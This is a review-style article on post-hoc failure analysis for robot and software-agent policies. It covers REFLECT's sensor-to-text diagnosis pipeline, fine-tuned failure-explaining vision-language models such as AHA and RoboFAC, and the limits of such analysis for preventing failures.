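# Post-hoc failure analysis of robot and agent policies, and its limits for prevention

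## What post-hoc failure analysis is

Post-hoc failure analysis is the study of a robot's or software agent's failed attempt at a task, using the record of that attempt. A model separate from the one that acted reads the record, judges whether the task failed, finds when it went wrong, explains the cause and usually proposes a correction. Engineers use the result to debug the system, and the system can sometimes use it to try again.

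*REFLECT* (Liu, Bahety and Song, 2023) prints a step-by-step log of a run in a simulated kitchen that illustrates the procedure. The robot's task is to boil water. It fills a pot at the sink, turns off the tap and picks up the pot at 34 seconds. Two seconds later, as the robot moves toward the stove, the log records an empty gripper and a sound labelled "something drops". The robot continues to the fourth burner, which it reaches at 44 seconds, and goes through the motion of putting down the pot it no longer holds.

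After the run, the diagnosing module goes through the robot's plan in order, using a language model (here GPT-4) to check whether the sensor readings at the end of each step match what the step should have achieved. Filling the pot passes, but putting it on the burner fails because the readings show four cold burners and an empty gripper. The module then queries GPT-4 again with the whole log up to 44 seconds, and GPT-4 generates the explanation that the robot had no pot to put down because it had dropped it at 36 seconds. A planning module can then turn this explanation into new steps, which would have to begin with fetching the pot and refilling it, since the log lists it as empty after the fall.

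### Policies, episodes and agents

A robot's *policy* is the program that chooses its next action from what it observes. The kitchen robot followed a written plan of ready-made motions, but in most current research the policy is a trained neural network. An *episode* is one attempt at a task from start to end, and its *trajectory* is the full record of observations and actions.

A *vision-language model* (VLM) takes images and text as input and outputs text. The diagnosing module is usually a VLM. A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) is a policy built on a VLM that outputs robot movement. *Towards Agentic Robots*, a survey by Qin, Wu and colleagues (2026), explains that training on robot trajectories connects the underlying VLM's existing knowledge of objects and instructions to the choice of actions.

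Many of these policies commit to several actions at once, called an *action chunk*. In *Body and Soul*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested Xiaomi-Robotics-1 in simulated kitchens. This VLA predicts 16 actions at a time, or about 0.8 seconds of motion. The researchers also audited 193 of its failed episodes and estimate that it went for the wrong target in 24% of failures and lost track of the task's order or progress in another 19%. Physical execution, which would include dropping a pot, accounts for 53%.

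A *software agent* is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, running code or messaging other models. It also leaves a trajectory. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes each step of that record as containing the agent's reasoning, its proposed action, the action it actually took and what the environment returned. When an agent misreads an instruction, there is no physical sign of the error, such as a dropped object. A wrong decision at step 7 may become visible only at step 50, after the agent has based many later decisions on it.

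### The four outputs of a diagnosis

Research groups divide diagnosis differently, but their categories reduce to four outputs: whether the task failed, when it failed, why it failed, and what to do now.

Even *whether* the task failed can be hard to determine. *PhyAgentOS* (2026) points out that a gripper can reach its commanded position, close correctly and still hold nothing, so a completed movement does not prove a completed task. The final scene does not always settle the question either, so the analysis needs a record of the episode. If an object slips out of the gripper in transit, a VLM that sees only the current image cannot tell whether the robot placed the object, dropped it or never picked it up. In the manufacturing experiments of *VLM-DEWM* (2026), models in that position consistently mistook the slip for a successful placement and moved on to the next step.

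The question of when a failure happened has more than one right answer. In the pot example, the drop came at 36 seconds and the first failed check at 44, and Liu and colleagues' module extracts both times. In *Diagnose, Correct, and Learn from Manipulation Failures via Visual Symbols*, Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ask for the video frame that signals an impending failure and, separately, for the subtask in which the failure began. Huo and colleagues look for the point at which the failure became inevitable, which can come well before anything looks wrong and matters most to anyone hoping to intervene.

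*Why* usually comes as a category plus a sentence or two of explanation. Ye, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *RoboFAC*, use six categories:

- a skipped step or a wrong object (errors of task planning)
- a wrong position or a wrong orientation of the gripper (errors of motion planning)
- a bad grasp or bad timing (errors of execution)

In one taxonomy, an object slipping from the gripper counts as a grasping error, defined as the gripper closing less far than the task requires. Zeng and colleagues would classify the same slip as "gripper state", and have a separate category for human interference.

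How deep such an explanation goes depends on what the record contains. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) prints a VLM's account of a robot arm that drops a blue cylinder. The model places the grasp in frames 5 to 7 and the slip in frame 8, which is easy to check. It then concludes that the arm lacked the grip strength or stability to hold on. But video does not show force, and an engineer would fix a weak grip differently from an unsteady lift. The kitchen run has a similar gap. GPT-4 correctly traced the failed placement to the drop but gave no cause for the drop. The log contains none, because Liu and colleagues injected their simulated failures by hand.

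The correction covers *what to do now*. Ye and colleagues distinguish high-level corrections, which list the subtasks that would get the robot back on course, from low-level ones, which give directions for moving the gripper. A high-level correction can be as short as two commands. In another of Liu and colleagues' boiling-water runs, the robot put the pot on the fourth burner but lit the second, and the correction plan was to turn off the second burner and turn on the fourth.

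### Reactive wrappers

A diagnosis can go into a report for engineers, or a system can act on it. A *reactive wrapper* is a diagnosing module that sits around an unchanged policy and acts only after it has observed a failure. Zeng and colleagues intend their guidance both for avoiding an impending failure and for recovering from one that has happened, so the same VLM could work inside a reactive wrapper or in a system that acts earlier.

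In *PhyAgentOS*'s household tests, for example, the policy first runs the whole episode alone. If the episode is judged a failure, a verifier compares the goal with the recorded evidence. The verifier can overturn a mistaken verdict or write a recovery instruction, in which case the policy continues from wherever the robot and objects are, without a scene reset or retraining.

Post-hoc failure analysis is attractive mainly because it leaves the policy unchanged. Training a VLA is expensive, and Ye and colleagues argue that separating failure reasoning from execution makes a robot more robust without retraining the policy. Shen and colleagues observe that a wrapper like *PhyAgentOS*, which intervenes only after an episode has failed, cannot spoil an episode that was going to succeed, but also cannot act while an error is still reversible. Their own system intervenes during execution. It rescued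 37 of the policy's 85 failures but lost 11 of the 115 episodes that the policy had solved alone.

Post-hoc analysis also needs little compute. *KITE* (Hosseinzadeh, Wong and Dayoub, 2026) uses an off-the-shelf VLM with no extra training. It selects a small, fixed number of high-motion frames and runs object detection and depth estimation only on those, so most of the processing does not grow with the length of the video. Post-hoc diagnosis also runs outside the control loop, so a slow answer does not stall the robot mid-movement.

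Finally, people can read the output. Liu and colleagues generate short explanations both to spare people the tedious execution logs and to let the robot correct itself. Hosseinzadeh and colleagues have their model cite frame numbers and timestamps so that readers can check the explanation against the video. A fluent explanation can still be wrong, and an engineer who trusts it will then fix the wrong problem.

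### From fault models to language models

Robots could diagnose some of their own failures well before people used language models to analyze logs. The older approach starts with a model of how an action should go, then looks for the part of the model that the failed attempt violated.

*Robot Action Diagnosis and Experience Correction by Falsifying Parameterised Execution Models* (Mitrevski, Plöger and Lakemeyer, 2021) describes a way to diagnose failed grasps by a Toyota robot that grasps drawer handles. From experience, the robot learns a set of relations that must hold for a grasp to succeed, such as the gripper not being above the handle. It also learns a function *F* that predicts the chance of success from the gripper's position *x*. After a failed grasp at *x*, the algorithm draws random positions from a normal distribution centred on *x* and tests each against the relations. If a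 position violates a relation, the algorithm treats that relation as a possible cause of the failure, because the failed grasp was close to violating it. If no position violates any relation, the algorithm widens the distribution by a fixed ratio and draws again.

To correct the failure, the algorithm samples positions on the side of *x* away from the violation, discards those that break a relation, and keeps the one with the highest *F*. The robot then learns from this corrected grasp as if it had actually made it. Mitrevski and colleagues report that a success model trained only on corrected failures gave the robot a reasonable success rate.

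The method can identify only failures that its relations cover. For example, if a robot reaches for a handle from too far away, the method gives no useful diagnosis unless the model includes a relation for being too far in front, which Mitrevski and colleagues had to add to their earlier model. Other work of the period was also narrow. Das and Chernova (2021) studied failures in picking up objects, and Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro (2022) covered two pick-and-place tasks.

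In 2023, Liu and colleagues removed much of that restriction by converting the sensor record into text and using a general language model to reason about it, which required no list of possible failures. Their system still depended on fixed lists of object states and sounds to write the text. AHA, a vision-language model trained specifically on robot failures, came later, as did the larger collections of failure videos from Ye and colleagues and from Zeng and colleagues.

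### The claim, and three meanings of "prevention"

In *Describe-Then-Act* (March 2026), Pappa, Romani and colleagues argue that post-hoc analysis is a computationally inexpensive reactive wrapper that is "fundamentally incapable of prevention". They name REFLECT and AHA as examples and call the product a "failure autopsy". They grant that such methods are "indispensable for data curation and debugging", but object that a robot's actions are often irreversible, so finding an error afterwards cannot replace stopping it in time.

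Pappa and colleagues make this claim while introducing DILLO, an alternative system that judges action chunks before the robot executes them. They argue for the claim but do not test it, since their success-rate experiments compare DILLO with the unassisted policy and include no post-hoc diagnoser. They also count monitors that score an episode while it is still running as reactive. The survey by Qin and colleagues instead separates checks before, during and after execution, puts REFLECT and AHA in the last group, and holds that the timing of a check determines which problems it can catch. Under that scheme, a monitor that raises an alarm mid-episode is a different tool from one that diagnoses a failure afterward, and a conclusion about one does not automatically apply to the other.

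Much also hangs on the word "prevention", which can mean at least three things.

Prevention can mean *averting this failure*, so that the pot never leaves the gripper. Something would have to change the robot's action before the grip gives way, and a module designed to act only after the pot falls is too late to do that. Pappa and colleagues have this sense in mind.

It can mean *saving the task in this attempt*. For example, after the pot falls, the robot picks it up, refills it and boils the water before the episode ends. Completing the task after a failure, within the same episode, is called a *recovery*. In *PhyAgentOS*, the wrapper raised the success rate of one VLA, π0.5, from 17.6% to 26.8% over 250 household episodes, a gain of 23 episodes. Some of that gain may come from overturned verdicts rather than physical recoveries. The wrapper did not prevent the original error in any of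 these episodes, because it acted only after the error had occurred.

It can also mean *avoiding the same failure in later attempts*, so that the robot grips the pot better next time. Mitrevski and colleagues aimed for this when they fed corrected grasps back into training. Huo and colleagues make the same distinction for software agents, between using a diagnosis to correct the current run and using it to keep the agent from repeating the mistake.

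The first two meanings are easy to confuse because one failure can be part of a larger one. When a robot drops a pot while trying to boil water, the drop is a failure, and it can also cause the whole episode to fail. A diagnosis made after the drop comes too late to prevent it, but may still help the robot boil the water, provided that enough of the episode is left and the fall did no damage the robot can't undo.

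## How a robot's recordings become a written explanation

REFLECT, which produced the boiling-water diagnosis, was the starting point for explaining robot failures with a general language model. It used GPT-4, now an old model, and gave it only text. Most of REFLECT therefore converts camera images, depth readings, sound and gripper positions into sentences, and GPT-4 can explain only what those sentences describe.

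### Three levels of summary

At the most detailed level, REFLECT builds a *scene graph* for every frame of the recording. This is a network whose nodes are objects with their states ("pot, filled with water") and whose links are the relations between them ("inside", "on top of"). An object detector outlines the objects in the image, and the depth readings place those outlines in 3D space as clouds of points. To decide an object's state, such as whether a microwave is open or closed, REFLECT uses CLIP, a model that maps images and text into the same numerical space, and picks the candidate description closest to the image.

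REFLECT uses hand-written geometric rules to determine eight relations. It treats two objects as touching if their point clouds come within 5 cm of each other. If they are touching, object A counts as inside object B when more than half of A's points lie within B's convex hull, the tightest convex shape that encloses B. A counts as on top of B when more than 70% of its points lie over B's footprint and more than 70% lie above B's upper edge. If the objects are 5 to 40 cm apart, the direction from one object's centre to the other's determines whether A is above, below, left or right of B. The robot is also a node in the graph, with a special link to whatever is in its gripper.

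To keep the graph small, REFLECT includes only objects mentioned in the robot's plan and objects related to them. For example, the boiling-water log includes a potato because it was next to the pot.

Objects also pass out of view, so REFLECT accumulates the point clouds into a running map of the scene. It adds new objects and replaces those that have moved. If an object vanishes while the robot is handling it, REFLECT deletes it from the map, because its location is now unknown.

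Sound gets similar treatment. REFLECT cuts out the quiet stretches of the audio and compares each remaining clip *s* with every label *l* on a fixed list, using a pre-trained model that maps sounds and text into a shared space:

C(s, l) = f₁(s) · f₂(l) / (‖f₁(s)‖ ‖f₂(l)‖)

Here f₁ turns the clip into a vector, f₂ does the same for the label, and C is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so it is highest when they point the same way. The label with the highest C goes into the log, even if none of the labels fits the sound.

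A graph for every frame is far too repetitive to hand to a language model, so the middle level keeps only key frames. A frame qualifies if it meets any one of these conditions:

- its scene graph differs from that of the previous frame
- the robot has just finished an action
- a sound starts or stops

REFLECT turns each key frame into a caption by filling in a template with the time, the robot's current action, the visible objects with their states and relations, and any sound. No language model can add invented details at this stage, but any detector errors end up in the captions. The 44 seconds of the boiling-water run up to the failed check produce about 15 short captions.

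The top level is even shorter, containing only the observation at the end of each subgoal, a step in the robot's plan such as "put pot in sink". Liu and colleagues added this level because it is hard to specify what every small movement should achieve, and much easier to judge whether the pot ended up in the sink.

### The questioning procedure

REFLECT works from the top level down. GPT-4 must answer each subgoal check with "yes" or "no". The checks in the boiling-water run went as follows.

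| Time | Subgoal | Observation at the end of the subgoal | GPT-4's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00:18 | Pick up pot | Empty pot in gripper | Yes |
| 00:25 | Put pot in sink | Pot inside sink, gripper empty | Yes |
| 00:28 | Turn on tap | Pot full, tap on, sound of running water | Yes |
| 00:31 | Turn off tap | Pot full, tap off | Yes |
| 00:34 | Pick up pot | Pot in gripper | Yes |
| 00:44 | Put pot on fourth burner | Four cold burners, no pot in view, gripper empty | No |

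The pot fell at 00:36, between the last two checks. Because REFLECT checks only at the end of each subgoal, the fall doesn't appear in the top level of the summary until 00:44. The eight-second delay doesn't harm the explanation, but it would matter to anyone trying to stop the fall.

A "no" answer triggers a step that Liu and colleagues call execution analysis. REFLECT takes the key-frame captions up to 00:44 from the middle level and gives them to GPT-4. The caption for 00:36 records the drop, which lets GPT-4 trace the failed check to its earlier cause.

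The gap can be much longer in real kitchens, where the robot moves more slowly. In one run shown by Liu and colleagues, at 00:55 the robot drops a knife while trying to slice a carrot, and the explanation puts the resulting failure at 01:18. In a real attempt at boiling water, something falls at 02:43 and the failed placement comes at 03:00. GPT-4 writes that the fallen object "might have been the pot or its contents", which is reasonable caution because a label like "something drops" does not identify the object.

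If every subgoal passes but the task still fails, REFLECT treats the plan as wrong and gives GPT-4 the plan, the success condition and the final state of the scene. It did this for the run in which the robot put the pot on the fourth burner and lit the second. The written plan lists only "stove burner" for both steps, so the mismatch is visible only in the final scene. GPT-4 identified it and, when asked for the most relevant time, gave 00:49, when the robot lit the burner.

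This second branch depends on the earlier answers being correct. GPT-4 is prompted to assume that the robot carried out every action successfully. If it has wrongly judged that a subgoal was met, it will look for a flaw in a plan that may have been fine.

### The correction planner

The last component prompts GPT-4 for a new plan. The prompt includes the task, the original plan, the explanation, the current state of the scene and the condition for success. It also includes the actions available to the robot, such as opening, slicing and pouring, and the constraint that the gripper can hold only one object. The new plan is not allowed to contain "if" statements, so it cannot include alternative steps in case the explanation is wrong.

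GPT-4 may still phrase a step in a way that the robot's software does not recognise. REFLECT therefore replaces each step with the executable action closest in meaning, as measured by a sentence-embedding model.

In one simulated coffee-making run, the robot could not put a mug in the coffee machine because a cup was already there. Given that explanation, GPT-4 planned to move the cup first. Without it, GPT-4 repeated the original plan, which would have failed for the same reason.

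### Results on RoboFail

To test REFLECT, Liu and colleagues assembled RoboFail, a dataset of 130 failed episodes. A hundred come from AI2-THOR, a simulated home, with ten failures for each of ten household tasks such as frying an egg or watering a plant. The other 30 come from 11 tasks in a toy kitchen, where a person operated a real robot arm by remote control.

Human raters compared each generated explanation with a reference explanation and decided by majority vote whether it was correct. A predicted failure time counted as correct if it fell within the time range marked for that failure in the dataset. A correction counted only if the task then succeeded, and the researchers report this measure only for simulation.

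The results below show how the full system and several reduced versions performed on execution failures, in which the robot did not carry out a step properly.

| Version | Explanation, simulated | Localisation, simulated | Correction, simulated | Explanation, real | Localisation, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full REFLECT | 88.4% | 96.0% | 79.1% | 68.8% | 93.8% |
| No staged questioning | 46.5% | 62.8% | 60.5% | 43.8% | 81.3% |
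| Subgoal summary only | 76.7% | 74.4% | 51.2% | 56.3% | 62.5% |
| Summary written by a language model | 55.8% | 67.4% | 65.1% | 37.5% | 75.0% |
| No sound | – | – | – | 50.0% | 68.8% |
| No explanation given to planner | – | – | 41.9% | – | – |

On planning failures, in which the plan itself was flawed, the full system explained 84.2% of the simulated cases and corrected 80.7%. It explained 78.6% of the real-world ones.

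REFLECT's score on execution failures fell from 88.4% in simulation to 68.8% on the real robot because there it had to rely on detectors that make mistakes. In simulation it received the true identity and state of every object, so those scores measure how well GPT-4 reasons over a nearly perfect description. The real-robot sample is also small, since the percentages imply 16 execution failures, of which REFLECT explained 11.

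Removing sound cut that to eight and correct localisations from 15 to 11. The microphone picks up events that the camera misses, like an object hitting the floor or a burner igniting under a pot that hides it. Sound made no difference to the scores on planning failures, as one would expect, since the evidence for a bad plan is usually in the plan and the final scene.

Removing the staged questions hurt performance more. When GPT-4 received the summary with a single open question about the failure, it correctly explained simulated execution failures about half as often. Its typical error was to stop at a symptom. In one egg-frying run, it explained that the robot had no egg in its gripper to put in the pan, but not why. With the subgoal checks, REFLECT traced the failure to an earlier step, "pick up egg", and the captions from that point showed that the fridge was closed.

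A language model was also worse than the templates at condensing the record. When Liu and colleagues had one summarise the full sensor log of the same run, it mentioned the robot's failed attempt to pick up the egg but left out the closed fridge. Captions from BLIP-2, a general image-captioning model, did worst, leading to a correct explanation for only one of the 16 real execution failures.

The explanation helps the planner, whose corrections succeeded in 79.1% of simulated execution failures with it and 41.9% without it. But the planner cannot always use an explanation that human raters accept. The version with only the subgoal summary gave correct explanations more often than the version with the machine-written summary (76.7% against 55.8%), yet its corrections succeeded less often (51.2% against 65.1%). For the dropped pot, it could report that the gripper was empty at the burner but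 not that the pot had fallen on the way, so its explanation was correct but of little help to a planner that has to retrieve the pot.

GPT-4's ability also mattered. In a run where the robot switched on the toaster before inserting the bread, the older GPT-3.5 reported only that the bread had not gone in, while GPT-4 identified that the robot had done the steps in the wrong order.

### What the text leaves out

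RoboFail is an easy test in some respects, because people staged all of its failures. In *FailBench*, a comparison of failure detectors across 14 datasets, Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) classify the real episodes as planned failures that follow a script, and note that none are successes. These episodes can therefore show how often a detector misses a failure, but not how often it raises a false alarm. Gemini 3 Flash, given only the silent video, missed 60% of the failures. REFLECT never had to decide whether an episode had failed, because its procedure starts from a known failure.

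Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) add in *Guardian* that the dataset covers few tasks and shows the real-world ones from a single camera. For their own benchmark, they ran a policy autonomously on a similar arm and labelled the resulting failures, which they consider more realistic than failures staged by an operator.

REFLECT also assumes that only the robot's actions change anything in the room. If a person moved the pot while the robot was busy elsewhere, the log would show that the pot was missing but not why, and GPT-4 might well attribute its absence to a robot error.

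Liu and colleagues identify low-level control as the weakness to address in future work. The text lists objects, states and spatial relations, but not how fast the arm moved or how far the gripper opened. A slightly wrong movement therefore leaves little trace in such a log until an object ends up in the wrong place.

Later systems no longer need to put everything into words, because a VLM can process images directly. *KITE*, for example, gives the model up to eight key frames, each paired with a top-down sketch of where the objects are. It also adds a short note on whether the gripper has gained or lost contact with the nearest object. KITE roughly estimates this from the images, recording a loss of contact if the outlines of gripper and object overlap less than in the previous key frame and their centres are farther apart. Hosseinzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that their selection of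 high-motion frames can miss failures that are very brief or involve little movement. Their scene graph also leaves out "inside" and "on top of", which REFLECT's subgoal checks depend on.

*ProTracer* (Dong, Hosseinzadeh and colleagues, 2026) addresses the control problem by adding the robot's own motion data. In one example, a gripper opens too early at 13.7 seconds while the scene still looks normal, and the resulting spill becomes visible only at 16.4 seconds. A system that uses only images will tend to date the failure to the spill.

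ProTracer reduces each arm's motion data to two signals, one for whether the gripper is opening, closing or still and one for whether the arm is moving. An algorithm looks for points where the pattern of these signals changes, such as the end of a reach or the start of a grasp, and takes key frames from those points. ProTracer then uses fixed rules to describe each interval in words, including how far the arm moved, how the wrist turned and what the gripper did. A VLM (Gemini 3.1 Pro) describes the key frames, then combines those descriptions with the motion text into a diagnosis.

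On episodes averaging 12 seconds, ProTracer placed the start of the failure within half a second of the human label in 71.18% of cases. Without the motion data, that figure fell to 30.79%, although the system could still tell failed episodes from successful ones almost perfectly. Without the images, its accuracy in identifying the type of failure fell from 72.91% to 15.02%. This suggests that the motion data mainly help establish when an episode went wrong, while the images mainly help establish what went wrong. Timing is less precise on longer episodes. On a set averaging 54 seconds, ProTracer came within half a second in 40.35% of cases. Each diagnosis takes 40 to 60 seconds, several times the length of a typical short episode.

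### Explanations for human helpers

REFLECT's explanations are meant for its own planner as much as for people. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2024) designed RONAR, the system in *I Can Tell What I Am Doing*, mainly for a person who has to understand a home robot and perhaps help it. RONAR narrates the robot's experience at a level of detail the user chooses. Alert mode mentions only what needs attention, info mode gives a plain summary, and debug mode includes joint names and numerical values. The language model also receives its earlier narrations to keep it from repeating itself.

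RONAR picks its key moments by adding up unusually large changes in the image and in the robot's joints until the total crosses a threshold. It also marks a moment whenever the robot starts a new step of its plan. This shortens the record from about 1,018 frames per run to about 30, but only 62% of failures had a remaining frame within 1.5 seconds of the moment of failure.

Wang and colleagues tested RONAR on 70 runs of a wheeled robot doing housework, which included 76 failures. They report a gain of around 11% over REFLECT in explaining failures, and similar results in locating them. The comparison puts REFLECT at a disadvantage because the robot had no microphone, so REFLECT had to run without sound.

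In a user study, 24 people tried to find and explain failures using different displays. People who had RONAR's narration were about as accurate as those who watched the raw video, but significantly faster. Adding plots of all the sensor readings to the video did not make people more accurate.

In one of these runs, the robot's extended arm caught on a chair that the camera could not see. Most participants concluded that the robot had failed to find the sink. RONAR's narration described the arm as slightly extended during a fast turn and included a warning about a possible obstruction. A helper would need such a warning promptly, but RONAR passes the data through a language model twice before any narration appears. Wang and colleagues say this makes it slow on a real robot.

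## Training vision-language models to name the cause

General-purpose VLMs are much better at noticing a failure than at explaining it, even when they see the images directly. Zeng and colleagues asked 16 models multiple-choice questions about real robot videos. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly judged whether the task had succeeded 93.13% of the time, but it chose the right type of failure only 40.73% of the time and the subtask where the failure began 33.48% of the time. However, about 87% of the recordings in the full dataset are failures, so a model that always answered "failed" would do nearly as well at judging success.

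Ye and colleagues attribute this weakness to general models' training data, which contains few detailed examples of robots failing. Large models are also slow. In tests on a real arm, GPT-4o took about 24 seconds to return a correction, while Ye and colleagues' much smaller model took about 7.

The usual remedy is *fine-tuning*, which means training an existing model further on examples of one kind of task. Robots fail often enough to supply examples, but a person normally has to watch each recording and write down what went wrong. Much of the research has therefore tried to produce labelled failures with less human work.

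### Failures made from successes

In *AHA*, Duan, Pumacay and colleagues (2025) avoided most of the manual labelling by causing the failures themselves. Their tool, FailGen, works in the robot simulator RLBench, which comes with successful demonstrations of each task. RLBench stores each demonstration as a series of keyframes, which are positions and orientations that the gripper must reach. The stretch between two keyframes is a subtask, such as grasping a cube.

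FailGen makes a training example in four steps:

1. It alters a keyframe of a successful demonstration according to one of seven failure modes.
2. It runs the altered version in the simulator.
3. It keeps that version only if the simulator's success check now reports a failure.
4. It fills in a template with a question about the subtask and an answer that names the failure mode.

| Failure mode | What goes wrong | How FailGen causes it |
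|---|---|---|
| Incomplete grasp | The gripper reaches the object but does not close | Leaves out the command to close |
| Inadequate grip retention (slip) | The object falls after a successful grasp | Releases the gripper shortly after it closes |
| Misaligned keyframe | The gripper goes to the wrong position | Shifts the position by up to half a metre |
| Incorrect rotation | The gripper turns to the wrong angle | Changes the angle by up to half a turn |
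| Missing rotation | The gripper does not turn when it should | Blocks rotation about one axis |
| Wrong action sequence | The robot acts out of order, such as moving a cube to a drawer before opening it | Reorders the keyframes |
| Wrong target object | The robot handles the wrong object, such as a green cup instead of a red one | Moves the keyframes to another object |

FailGen tries every failure mode at every keyframe. Across 79 tasks, this produced about 49,000 question-answer pairs with images. In one pair, the robot is picking up a hockey stick. The question is whether it succeeded and, if not, why, and the answer is that the stick slipped out of the gripper. FailGen introduced the cause of each failure, so nobody has to work it out.

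AHA, the model that Duan and colleagues fine-tuned on this data, has 13 billion parameters. It receives the images as a grid, with a row for each camera and a column for each keyframe. They mixed the failure data with 665,000 general questions about images and 100,000 object-finding examples so that the model would keep its general knowledge.

They scored its answers in four ways:

- *Binary success* is the share of questions on which the model is right about whether the subtask succeeded.
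- *ROUGE-L* measures the longest series of words that the generated and reference answers share in the same order.
- *Cosine similarity* is the measure that REFLECT uses to match sounds with labels, applied here to the two answers.
- *Fuzzy match* is another language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how well the two answers agree in meaning.

ROUGE-L favours AHA, because a model trained on template answers tends to use the template's wording. Binary success and fuzzy match better indicate whether the diagnosis is right. The table uses these two measures to compare AHA with GPT-4o, which received five worked examples in its prompt.

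| Test set | AHA, binary success | GPT-4o, binary success | AHA, fuzzy match | GPT-4o, fuzzy match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks in RLBench | 70.2% | 61.1% | 0.768 | 0.776 |
| A different simulator (ManiSkill) | 100% | 97.1% | 0.633 | 0.630 |
| Real robot (RoboFail) | 64.3% | 57.1% | 0.465 | 0.418 |

In both simulators, AHA's explanations were about as accurate in meaning as GPT-4o's. On real recordings, AHA did slightly better than GPT-4o, but its fuzzy match score fell from 0.768 to 0.465. The test set of real recordings seems small, since the percentages fit a set of 56 questions, of which AHA would have answered 36 correctly and GPT-4o 32.

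AHA was also less confident on real data. The average probability it gave to the words of its answers fell from 0.670 on the RLBench tasks to 0.292 on RoboFail. A system could perhaps use low confidence to flag diagnoses for checking.

Templates also limit how much a correct answer can contain. In one real episode, a robot was placing an apple in a bowl, and AHA's answer was that this was not the right action sequence for the task. The answer matches the reference exactly but does not identify which action was out of order, and a planner would need that information. Duan and colleagues still found AHA's feedback useful for revising simulated plans and the reward functions used to train robots.

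### More realistic failure data

AHA was trained on still images of failures in one simulator. Ye and colleagues switched to video and added questions about how to correct the error. Their RoboFAC dataset has 9,440 failed episodes, all but 480 of them simulated, and 78,623 question-answer pairs. As in FailGen, code replaces a correct movement with a faulty one, and for position and angle errors it records the faulty pose. GPT-4o wrote the reference explanations and corrections from the video and a description of the injected error, and people screened the results.

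Ye and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 60,000 of the simulated pairs. It averaged 79.10 out of 100 across their test categories, compared with 57.42 for GPT-4o. (The abstract gives the advantage as 34.1%, which does not match these averages.) On real video, the gap narrowed to about 3 points, with scores of 68.94 and 65.89. General models were slightly better at recognising the task and detecting failure in real video, while the fine-tuned model was better at planning and corrections.

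Zeng and colleagues used only real recordings for their dataset, ViFailback. It contains 5,202 episodes of a two-armed robot attempting 100 tasks, with 58,128 question-answer pairs. A person controlled the robot in 4,995 of the episodes and the VLA π0.5 controlled it in the other 207, so few of the failures come from a trained policy.

To make labelling faster, annotators draw the correction on a video frame, using seven symbols. A straight arrow shows where the gripper should move, in red for forward or back, green for left or right, and blue for up or down. A curved arrow shows which way it should turn. A crosshair marks the correct target, and a linked pair marks two things that should line up. The other three show that the gripper should be open or closed, that it should stop, or that something should return to an earlier state. A large VLM drafts explanations from these marks and the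 other labels, and people correct the drafts.

The fine-tuned model, ViFailback-8B, answered 93.70% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 54.64% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On written explanations of the cause, ViFailback-8B scored 83.97%, compared with 60.53% for the best of the other models. However, the test resembles the training data. Of the 100 tasks, 95 appear in the training set, so at most five of the 22 test tasks can be new to the model.

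The multiple-choice questions about movement also give the model the relevant frame, which a robot diagnosing its own failures would have to find itself. When ViFailback-8B had to find the failure before saying how the gripper should have moved to avoid it, its score fell from 93.15% to 47.95%.

*Learning Actionable Manipulation Recovery via Counterfactual Failure Synthesis* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) introduces Dream2Fix, a system designed to produce realistic videos of failures without collecting real ones. It starts with a recording of a real success and alters the robot's actions around the moment when the gripper opens or closes. A *world model*, which predicts the result of an action, then generates a video of the altered attempt. In the resulting failures, the gripper is off target, closes too late, closes too weakly or stays open.

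Automatic checks discard videos that do not show a real failure, look distorted or imply impossible movements. They removed 41.9% of the videos and left more than 120,000 examples. Because each alteration is known exactly, Dream2Fix can also compute the correction, such as moving the gripper two steps back along one axis and three steps along another.

Li and colleagues grade corrections with partial credit. For an off-target gripper, the score is

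accuracy = (s_type + s_stage + s_x + s_y) / 4

Here s_type is 1 if the model names the right type of failure, s_stage is 1 if it names the right stage, and each is 0 otherwise. s_x and s_y are 0 if the correction goes the wrong way along that axis. If the direction is right, they start at 1 and lose a third for each step the distance is off. A model that gets the type and stage right, is one step off along x and goes the wrong way along y would score (1 + 1 + 0.67 + 0) / 4 = 0.67, even though its correction makes the error along y worse.

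By this measure, the fine-tuned model scored 81.3% on synthetic videos, compared with 19.7% for GPT-4o. On 100 recordings from a real robot, it scored 47.2%, ahead of Gemini 3 Flash at 37.4%. The fine-tuned model was better than the original at proposing corrections but worse at recognising that something had failed. On the real recordings, the original model correctly judged success or failure 93% of the time, compared with 82% for the fine-tuned one.

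### Judging an action against its intent

By November 2026, the strongest general models could diagnose many failures without fine-tuning, provided they knew what the robot was trying to do. *AgentRoboCritic* (Du, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) studied robots controlled directly by GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model that can write numerical movement commands. A movement can be hard to judge on its own. If the gripper stops beside a block, it may have missed the block, or the model may have positioned it there for the next move.

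Du and colleagues resolve this by making the policy state its intent with every command. In one example, the intent is to lower the gripper the last five millimetres and close it around a purple block. The control software rejects any command without a stated intent.

A separate critic, also GPT-6 Astra, receives the task, the stated intent, the command and camera images from before and after the action. For a grasp, it also sees images of the lift that follows. The critic decides whether the action achieved its intent and sorts failures into seven modes:

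- *grasp*: the robot does not get hold of the object, or loses it
- *alignment*: a held object or an intended contact misses its target, as when a plug ends up beside the socket
- *interference*: the robot knocks into something or moves in an unintended way
- *effect*: a tool makes contact but does not do its job
- *incomplete motion*: a movement stops short and no more specific mode applies
- *choice*: the action contradicts the object, category or order in the stated intent
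- *unresolved*: the action failed but the images do not show why

To check the critic, people labelled 400 actions, including 264 failures, using the same information the critic had. The table shows how often each of several critics agreed with these labels. The failure-mode column covers only the 264 failures, and the cost is for the whole test.

| Critic | Outcome | Failure mode | Outcome and failure mode both right | Cost |
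|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 79.25% | 80.68% | 71.25% | $26.06 |
| GPT-6 Astra, without the intent | 25.25% | 25.00% | 24.50% | $25.18 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 78.25% | 72.73% | 71.00% | $26.52 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B before fine-tuning | 52.50% | 32.58% | 34.75% | $1.34 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B after fine-tuning | 76.25% | 74.24% | 67.75% | $0.79 |

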